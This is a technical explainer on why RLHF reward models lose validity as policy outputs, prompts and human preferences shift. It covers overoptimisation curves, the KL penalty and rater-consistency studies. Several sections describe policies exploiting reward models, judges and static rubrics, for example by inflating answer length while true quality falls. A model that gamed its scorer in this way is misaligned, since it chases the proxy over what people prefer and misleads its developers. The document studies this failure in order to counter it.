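# Keeping reward models valid as human preferences and model outputs change

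## What a reward model learns and the kinds of change that make it wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict which answers people prefer. AI developers use reward models to train language models, including the ones behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and a language model may produce thousands of answers at each step of its training, too many to pay people to read. So people judge a sample of answers, and the reward model learns to imitate their judgements and then scores the answers produced in training.

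This works as long as the sample resembles what the reward model has to score. But the language model changes as it trains, users ask new questions, and people change their minds about what makes a good answer. After any of these changes, the reward model can keep giving confident scores that no longer match what people want.

### The training procedure

Developers start with a language model that predicts text and fine-tune it to imitate good answers to example prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard steps that follow. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model being adjusted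 is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

A comparative label records which of two answers a person preferred. An absolute label records whether a person found one answer acceptable, or how they rated it on a scale. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. Raters may also mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred. That answer may still be bad, because the rater only judged it better than the other one. Lambert puts a small contract with a labelling company at about $500,000, and this expense gives developers a reason to keep training on labels they already have.

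The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. To fit that number to comparisons, developers need a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

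$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two scores are 3.2 and 2.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training then lowers the average of the following loss over all the labels, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

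$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. If many people judge the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of people who chose the first answer, so a gap of 1 is right for a pair that splits people 73 to 27. If opinion later moves to an even split, the right gap becomes 0, but the fitted reward model still returns a gap of 1.

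As Lambert points out, the formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the labels don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. This matters to anyone who monitors average scores for signs of trouble. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used one public reward model to score the labelled answers in three public datasets. The rejected answers in one dataset averaged 12.08, while the preferred answers in another averaged −4.23. *Rufus-Air* warns against ranking the datasets by these averages, because the scores have no common zero point.

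In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually the score minus a penalty:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model (normally the fine-tuned model the policy started from), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy writes. If $\beta$ is 0.05, a move of 20 nats incurs a penalty of 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than that. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy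 near the kind of answer the reward model was trained on, and so to prevent the worst overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

This step needs prompts but no labels, and no person reads the answers. *Rufus-Air* used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, without the labels, and had the reward model score the policy's answers. If the reward model is wrong about those new answers, nothing in the training loop will correct it.

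### Measuring whether the scores are right

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred. Guessing gets 50%. Even a perfect reward model normally scores below 100% because people disagree. If they split 73 to 27 on a pair, it can match only 73% of their verdicts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures both accuracy and calibration, a separate property. When a calibrated reward model predicts choices with 73% confidence, about 73% of those predictions are correct.

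A reward model's accuracy figure applies to the prompts, answers and judges used to measure it. A score of 80% on last year's comparisons is weak evidence of how well the model judges this month's answers. Even a current figure is indirect evidence of how good the policy becomes, which is what developers care about. Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

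Tracking true quality throughout a training run would require researchers to keep paying people to judge new answers, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a simulation that later work has often copied. A larger "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), stood in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed. In this simulation, the gold score is treated as true quality, and it costs almost nothing to compute for any answer.

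One early use was to test the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It is therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty, but it is a reason not to rely on the penalty to keep a reward model accurate.

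In the simulation, the gold model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, its standards never change, and the prompts come from one fixed source. This isolates the effect of changes in the policy, but it also means that experiments of this type cannot show what happens when people change their minds. Gao and colleagues note two further limits: reward models may resemble one another in ways that they do not resemble people, and the setup ignores any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

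### Four kinds of change

A comparative label comes about in stages. A user supplies a prompt, the policy writes two answers, and a person gives a verdict $\ell$. The probability of the complete record is a product with one part for each stage, a factorisation that Ackermann and colleagues also use:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\;\cdot\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

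Prompt shift is a change in what users ask, relative to the labelled prompts. Output shift is a change in the answers the policy produces, relative to the labelled answers. Preference change is a change in the judgement people would give on the same prompt and the same answers. Rater inconsistency is one person giving different verdicts on the same item without any lasting change of view. A cooking assistant could meet all four:

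| Kind of change | Example | Part of the product that moves | Statistical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | Users who once asked for dinner ideas now ask about diets for diabetes | $P(x)$ | Covariate shift |
| Output shift | The assistant used to give short recipes and now adds a page of tips to each | $\pi(y \mid x)$ | Covariate shift |
| Preference change | Last year most users liked a chatty introduction; shown the same two answers today, most choose the one without it | $P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ | Concept drift |
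| Rater inconsistency | A rater picks the short recipe before lunch, the long one after, and the short one again next day | None; it pulls $P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ towards one half from the start | Label noise |

The statistical terms are older than RLHF. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Concept drift, which they prefer to call concept shift, is a change in that relation while the distribution of the inputs stays fixed. A reward model's input is the prompt together with both answers, so prompt shift and output shift both count as covariate shift. Usage varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely used review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and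 labels, and reserves "actual drift" for a change in the relation between them. A tool advertised as detecting drift may therefore monitor only the inputs, in which case it cannot detect a change in preferences.

Covariate shift does harm even though people's preferences stay the same, because a reward model only approximates those preferences and fits them best where there were labels. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error on the policy's answers by combining the reward model's error on its training data with the distance between that data and what the policy now produces. A reward model can also be unreliable on some prompts from the start. When the *Rufus-Air* developers tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward model could not score the answers consistently, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning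 and at following instructions.

Researchers can separate the two input shifts in an experiment. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) isolates prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers for both. To isolate output shift, it keeps the prompts fixed and tests on new answers from two versions of a language model. Outside such experiments, the changes occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models across public datasets that differ in their prompts, answers and labelling rules, and concludes that no single difference explains the lost accuracy. A live assistant faces changes in both the inputs and their relation to the labels, a case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues called "impossible to solve". They were judging the methods of 2012, and fresh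 labels on current prompts and answers avoid much of the difficulty.

Preference change and rater inconsistency are the hardest two to tell apart, because both show up as conflicting verdicts. For the pair that splits 73 to 27, it could be that 27% of people firmly prefer the second answer, that everyone prefers the first but slips 27% of the time, or that the labels come from two different months and opinion moved in between. The Bradley–Terry loss leads to the same gap of 1 in every case. Standard practice assumes random slips around a fixed preference, in which case more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions that assumption, because a rater's verdict may depend on hours worked, breaks taken or what the rater has just read, and datasets typically record none of this. If most labels come from tired raters, collecting more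 of them only gives a more precise estimate of what tired people choose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a related objection about moral judgements, which is that data from a single session cannot show whether a person's view is stable. Testing that requires asking the same people the same question again later.

### Scorers in 2026

Many developers no longer rely on a Bradley–Terry model alone. The scorer may also be a language model that judges the answer, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, a language model trained to judge scores each answer on separate criteria, and the reward is the mean of those scores. *Rufus-Air* uses a conventional reward model but only in the final stage of training, because its developers consider a learned reward especially vulnerable to exploitation and drift.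 *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with both types of model. According to the report, models that return only a score give less noisy signals than language-model judges but are easier for the policy to exploit.

Rubrics also go out of date. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that criteria fixed throughout training become less informative as the policy changes, and *AMARIS* (2026) adds that a policy can exploit gaps in a static rubric much as it exploits a reward model. Changes in preferences affect rubrics too. For example, a criterion that rewards chatty introductions will keep doing so after users tire of them. A person can read a rubric and delete an outdated criterion, but finding an outdated preference in a trained reward model requires comparing its scores with new human judgments. A trained judge that uses a rubric can have both an outdated rubric and outdated learned preferences. For Nemotron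 3.5, the developers added newly collected preference data to the training mix.

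## Why accuracy falls as the policy's outputs move away from the labelled data

Suppose that people judge an answer only by its length, and that the true quality of an answer of $L$ words is

$$q(L) = \frac{L}{100} - \frac{L^2}{40{,}000}.$$

An answer's quality rises with its length, peaks at 1 at 200 words, and then falls. People's preferences always follow this curve. The labelled answers are 50 to 150 words long, so the longer answer in any pair is better. A reward model that learns "longer is better" therefore ranks all of these pairs correctly.

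Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards longer answers, because they score higher. The table shows this as the policy's typical answer gets longer, for a reward model that adds half a point per 100 words.

| Typical length | Reward model's score | True quality | Correctly ranked pairs, among answers within 50 words of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100% |
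| 200 words | 1.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 300 words | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0% |
| 400 words | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column follows from the difference in quality between two answers, which is $(L_1 - L_2)(400 - L_1 - L_2)/40{,}000$. The longer answer is better only when the two lengths add up to less than 400. Any two answers of 250 to 350 words add up to at least 500, so the longer one is always worse. The reward model gets all of those pairs wrong, and training rewards the policy for writing worse answers. Meanwhile, the score rises steadily, and the reward model still ranks all the original held-out pairs correctly.

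Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate the same failure. They also report seeing trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Why more labels of the same kind may not help

The labels in the example give weak evidence that the curve bends. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, 57.7% prefer 100 words to 50, but only 54.7% prefer 150 words to 100. Distinguishing those percentages at two standard errors takes about 2,100 verdicts on each pair. If the labels always mark the better answer, as in many simulations, this evidence disappears because every verdict favours the longer answer. A reward model that can only fit a straight line can't use the evidence at all.

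Ackermann and colleagues give the general argument. Write $\theta$ for the reward model's adjustable numbers and $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ for its expected loss on answers from policy $\pi$. Let $\theta_1$ be the best possible fit on the first policy's answers, the one that unlimited labels would lead to, and $\theta_i$ the best possible fit on the answers of a later policy $\pi_i$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_1) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_i).$$

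In words, the reward model that is best for the old answers can, by definition, do no better on the new answers than the one that is best for the new answers. It usually does worse, assuming that no setting of $\theta$ reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then favours accuracy on answers that are common in the labelled data over accuracy on rare ones. New answers require a different trade-off, and more labels on old answers only make the fit to the old answers more precise. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, one setting of $\theta$ would be best everywhere and the two sides would be equal.

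In the length example, the straight line that best fits answers of 50 to 150 words rises by about half a point per 100 words, while the one that best fits answers of 250 to 350 words falls by the same amount. When people compare a 250-word answer with a 350-word one, they choose the shorter answer 62% of the time, but the first line predicts 38%. Its average loss on that pair is 0.785, compared with 0.663 for the second line and 0.693 for always predicting 50%.

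The inequality doesn't determine how large the damage is or when it occurs. It also doesn't imply that accuracy on pairs must fall, since a policy could move to answers that are easier to rank. Ackermann and colleagues found that accuracy did fall in a toy task, where an "answer" is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly as the policy moved, while the true reward rose at first and then declined. They chose a reward model far too small to fit the surface well, so the task demonstrates the mechanism but not how severe it is in a large language model.

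The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* sets a limit on the damage. For rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error on the policy's answers is at most

$$C \times (\text{root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution}), \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{labelled}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

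The ratio compares how often a prompt and answer appear now with how often they appeared in the labelled data. Suppose a style made up 1% of the labelled answers but makes up half of the policy's answers now. Then $C$ is about 5, and a typical error of 0.05 on the labelled data could become an average error of 0.25. Prompt shift has its own factor, and the two multiply, so a factor of 2 for prompts and 5 for answers allows errors to grow tenfold. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual error may be much smaller. If the policy writes answers that could never have appeared in the labelled data, $C$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

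### Coverage and margins

Even a reward model flexible enough to represent people's preferences must learn them from a finite set of labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this case and finds that accuracy on a new set of answers depends on two properties.

A reward model's accuracy on new answers depends on the margin and on coverage, also called connectivity. The margin is the gap in true score between the two answers in a pair. A small error in the estimated scores can reverse the ranking if the gap is narrow, but not if it is wide. Coverage depends on how differently two candidate reward models score the labelled pairs, relative to how differently they score the new answers. Connectivity is the lowest value of that ratio for any two candidates. If it is close to zero, some candidates agree on nearly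 everything that people labelled but disagree on the new answers, so the labels aren't enough to choose between them.

The length example has this defect. The true curve and the straight line give score gaps that differ by at most about 0.06 for any two labelled answers, but by a full point for answers of 250 and 350 words.

Their guarantee combines the two properties. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D \times \text{complexity}}{k^2 \times \text{connectivity}},$$

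where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as labels accumulate. Good coverage can't rescue pairs that are nearly tied. In their synthetic tests, choosing comparisons to raise connectivity improved accuracy only where the margins were already wide enough.

To try the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, with fresh labels from a stronger reward model. Nobody knows the true margins in such data, so they used the gaps in the fitted models' scores instead.

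| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but still gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two safety-focused datasets with poor coverage. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but much wider margins, and gives the highest accuracy. The relationship is loose, though, since PKU-SafeRLHF has lower values than HH-RLHF on both measures and slightly higher accuracy. With four datasets and one test set, there is enough evidence to treat poor coverage as a warning sign, but too little to predict accuracy from coverage.

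Training can move the policy's answers out of the labelled region and, if the policy also approaches the best it can do, make its answers to the same prompt harder to tell apart. In the length example, the widest gap in true quality is 0.5 between 50 and 150 words, but only 0.06 between 150 and 250 words.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Atari games gave an early demonstration, because researchers can check a learned reward against the game's own score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new game-playing policy against it from scratch. The reward model's score went up while the game score collapsed, even though the frozen model was the best of several training runs. Leike and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of new feedback, because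 people who keep labelling during training can correct a loophole after the policy has found it.

Gao and colleagues later measured the whole rise and fall in language models, using their gold reward model as the truth. They optimised against the smaller reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy stays as it is, writes $n$ answers, and the answer with the highest score wins. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

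$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

Each method has its own constants: $a$ governs the early gain, and $b$ governs how fast the gain turns into loss. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning and $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$. It falls back to zero at $e$ times the peak distance for reinforcement learning and twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$. Since KL is the square of $d$, these points are at about 7.4 times and 4 times the KL at the peak. A reinforcement learning run that peaked at 20 nats would have lost its entire gain by about 148 nats.

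Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so their scores stayed useful under more optimization. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

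Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers by score would then give half the apparent improvement, but true quality would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers leaving the region where the reward model had learned a valid pattern. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they didn't test it separately.

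### What later work confirmed and changed

The reinforcement learning formula also applies to methods that adjust the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and found that the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. The smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated.

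Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Once the budget exceeds what the labels can support, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Tests of the dependence on $M$ used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. It fit clearly better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model it fit no better than plain $\log M$, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting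 of fixed answers, with no policy training or human labels.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies using language-model judges that chose between pairs of each policy's latest stories. Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judge trained the better policy. One judge reached 79.2% partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, but the earlier version produced the better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size than judges that answered at once, yet policies trained with the quick judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The shift in the policies' outputs is a plausible cause, but the two types of judge were also trained by different methods, and the paper leaves the cause open.

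Their experiment also exposes a weakness in the gold-model method. A gold model can itself become less accurate when outputs shift, and a rising gold score is then weak evidence that people would like the outputs. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on stories written by people, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes, but it was then used to rate stories written by trained policies. In one of the sets it rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different judge compared stories from the two approaches, it preferred those from policies trained with the quick judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

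All these curves are for a fixed reward model. Refitting the model on new answers changes the curves, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank over successive retraining rounds.

### Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers

Benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this accuracy can mislead when the policy's own answers differ substantially from those. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), citing work from 2022, reports that reward models lose calibration at high scores because the labelled answers came from the initial model and were mostly of low quality.

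Accuracy is easiest to measure directly where an answer key exists, and in those cases it can stay steady during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge to reward a small policy on questions with known answers, and checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the share of correct answers for all 100 steps. The judge's probabilities also continued to match the policy's success rate, although none of these answers had been used to calibrate the judge.

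Output shift therefore doesn't always ruin a reward. However, the run was short, and correctness is an easier target than preference. Extra length or a change in style doesn't make a correct answer wrong, but it can make people dislike an answer they would otherwise have liked. For preferences, the check requires people to judge a sample of the policy's current answers.

### What the KL penalty buys and what it costs

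If training could maximise the score minus the KL penalty exactly, the policy would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its original probability times a factor that depends on its score. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.05$), a lead of half a point multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With a stronger one ($\beta = 0.5$), it multiplies them by 2.7. So a weak penalty stops the policy from adopting an overrated style only if that style was extremely rare to begin with.

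The formula includes the reward model's score but no measure of whether that score is right. In the length example, going from 150 to 200 words raises the score by 0.25 and true quality by 0.06. Going from 200 to 250 words raises the score by another 0.25 but lowers true quality by 0.06. If the three lengths are equally likely under the reference model, the penalty limits the harmful increase in length exactly as much as the helpful one.

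There is evidence that penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point can greatly limit its improvement. Ackermann and colleagues took a summarisation policy, kept its original reward model and, partway through training, began measuring the penalty from a more recent policy instead of the starting one. The share of summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The old penalty had been preventing improvements that the original reward model could still guide. Correcting the reward model as well, by giving more weight to old labels that resemble the new answers, raised the share further. This was a single run with a 1-billion-parameter model. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and found the highest gold rating at the weakest, though the doubts about their gold judge also apply to that rating.

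Keeping the policy close to the initial model also helps it retain older skills, whatever the quality of the reward model. Lambert describes experiments in which a model's forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked its KL divergence from the initial model, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Loosening the KL penalty may therefore cause the policy to lose older skills even when the reward model seems reliable.

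A small KL divergence doesn't prove that a policy is safe either. Gao and colleagues note that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour, while other changes increase KL without affecting quality. Reinforcement learning also raises KL far more than best-of-$n$ sampling does, so a safe KL limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other.

The rule from Aouad and colleagues at least indicates how the limit should grow with the data. They prove one bound on what any method could achieve and another on what some method does achieve. Each extra nat of useful budget takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons under the first bound and about 7.4 times as many under the second, so doubling the number of comparisons adds between 0.35 and 0.7 of a nat.

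## How fast people's judgements of AI answers change

In the length example, the reward model failed even though people's preferences stayed the same, but real preferences also change. Measuring how fast they change requires judgements of the same answers at different times, which most preference datasets lack. The available measurements cover periods from three days to fifteen months. Differences over a few days mainly reflect rater inconsistency. A trend that continues in one direction for months is better evidence that preferences have changed.

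### Repeated verdicts within days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

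Three days is a short time in which to change one's standards, so suppose that nobody did. Each person has a settled preference on each pair, and each verdict departs from it with probability $e$, independently of the other verdict. Two verdicts then agree if both are faithful or both are slips:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2e(1-e) = 0.32 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.2.$$

Even a perfect model of a person's settled view would therefore match a single label only 80% of the time. By the same calculation, about 15% of "much better" labels and 29% of "slightly better" labels differ from the person's settled view, which limits a perfect model to 85% and 71% accuracy. The researchers tested the paper's reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly.

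The 20% figure is rough. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 32%, and the 75 verdicts came from only ten people, so they carry less information than verdicts from 75 different people would. A move to the scale's middle option, "about the same", also counted as disagreement, so outright reversals were probably rarer.

The assumption that every pair has the same slip rate errs in the other direction, because any uneven spread of slips lowers the best possible accuracy. Suppose people never waver on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They again agree with themselves 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%. Agreement of 68% therefore allows an accuracy of at most 80%. Repeating questions helps where slips are independent. With a slip rate of 20%, the majority of three verdicts matches the settled view about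 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. The bound is too low, because it comes from comparing two labels that both contain slips. If the experts shared a single view and each slipped about 17% of the time, they would agree with one another about 71% of the time, but a model of the shared view would match each of them about 83% of the time. The 71.4% figure also doesn't prove that the experts hold different views, since people who judged the same chatbot answers again agreed with themselves no more often than that.

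### Why one person gives two answers

The same person's absolute labels can also vary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

In 44 of those 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the language model were exactly the same. The researchers had already selected these cases for a gap of at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical text. They do illustrate why it happens. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

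| Type | What the rater is doing | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference, but answers because the task requires it | 25 | Scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Builds a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Scored a neutral answer about a celebrity as a role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
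| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task or the answer | 4 | Scored an answer that merely repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Has a real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | 1 | Scored an answer agreeing with a political statement 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The sorting takes judgement because, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap. They separate the two by asking whether the text gives a person anything to have a preference about. Firmer diagnoses need planned tests, such as repeating an item on another day, rewording it or swapping the order of the answers. These tests don't detect raters who consistently interpret the same word in different ways. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will look consistent.

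Raters' slips may also not cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters err towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

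### Two weeks to six months

*Moral Change or Noise?* has the largest set of planned repeats. Its participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients' positions shuffled so that participants would not recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

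People went against their own most frequent choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so least often when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and more often when the facts were mixed. These percentages are directly comparable to $e$, and imply that two verdicts from the same person would agree about 89% of the time on the comparison people judged most consistently and 68% on the one they judged least consistently.

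The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how far the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart, though only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Repeated verdicts | Model from session to session | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
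| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few facts, and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, but from a broader start |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept weighing many facts |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Kept weighing many facts, and changed the weights |

A split at the median puts about half the people on each side whatever the data look like, so the count of 153 people is not an estimate of how common instability is. The counts do show that the two kinds of instability usually occur together in the same person.

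A small preference model fitted to each person made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. When the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, error for the least stable group kept rising with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was clear for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and borderline for the second ($p = 0.06$). Slips at a constant rate would have reduced accuracy equally throughout, so something changed over time, perhaps the weights people gave to the facts or how often they slipped as they tired of the task. We can't tell which from the choices alone, and only a change in the weights might be one that a developer should follow.

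Labelling can change how people label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues each, spend two weeks on about 175 others, and then label the first 30 again from scratch. People repeated only 65% of their original technique labels. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 before, 1,816 after), but people used the technique called "labelling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less, which suggests they were learning to draw a distinction. Experts' two sets of labels agreed more closely than non-experts' did (0.51 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement).

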